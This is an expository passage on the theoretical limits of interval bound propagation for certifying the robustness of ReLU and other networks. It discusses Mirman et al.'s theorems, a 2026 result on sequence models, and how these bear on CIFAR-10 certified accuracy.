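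The general proof by Mirman and colleagues uses the same boundary. A network that is robust at all radii below 1 must output 0 at both −1 and 1. They show that if a ReLU network has the same output at two different points on a line, the interval bounds for some range strictly between those points include that output. Here that output is 0, so the bounds cannot prove that the network's output is positive over that range, even though it is.

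They also prove a stronger limit for networks with only one hidden layer. If points spaced 2 apart have alternating labels, interval analysis cannot certify a radius of α around $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more of them. At a radius of 0.5, nine points are too many, although a network with one hidden layer can be robust on any number of them. This happens because every change of direction in the output requires slopes that partly cancel, while interval analysis adds up their sizes. The limit does not apply to deeper networks, since Baader and colleagues' theorem covers such data.

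Both negative results are about ReLU networks. appliedAI's summary of work on networks whose units compute L∞ distances describes a proof that a shallow one can reach 100% robust accuracy on well-separated data. The network needs as many units as there are training examples.

A newer theorem describes in more detail how interval errors build up, but for models that read sequences rather than images. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that repeated steps need not loosen the bounds if each step only rescales the model's internal values by non-negative factors. If a step also rotates them, the bounds can grow without limit while the true values shrink. In one example, each step multiplies a vector's length by 0.85 and the width of its interval bounds by 1.2. After ten steps, a deviation in the starting values has shrunk to a fifth of its size,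 while the bounds on it are six times as wide. This does not change the conclusions about image classifiers.

Mirman and colleagues' three-point theorem does much less to explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy than they claim, because it requires proofs at every radius up to half the distance between points. On CIFAR-10, that half-distance is about 27/255 for the closest training images of different classes, while researchers certify networks at 2/255 or 8/255. At those budgets, none of the theorems here rules out a network with high certified accuracy. The difficulty may instead be the size such a network would need, or finding it by gradient descent, but these theorems do not settle either question.
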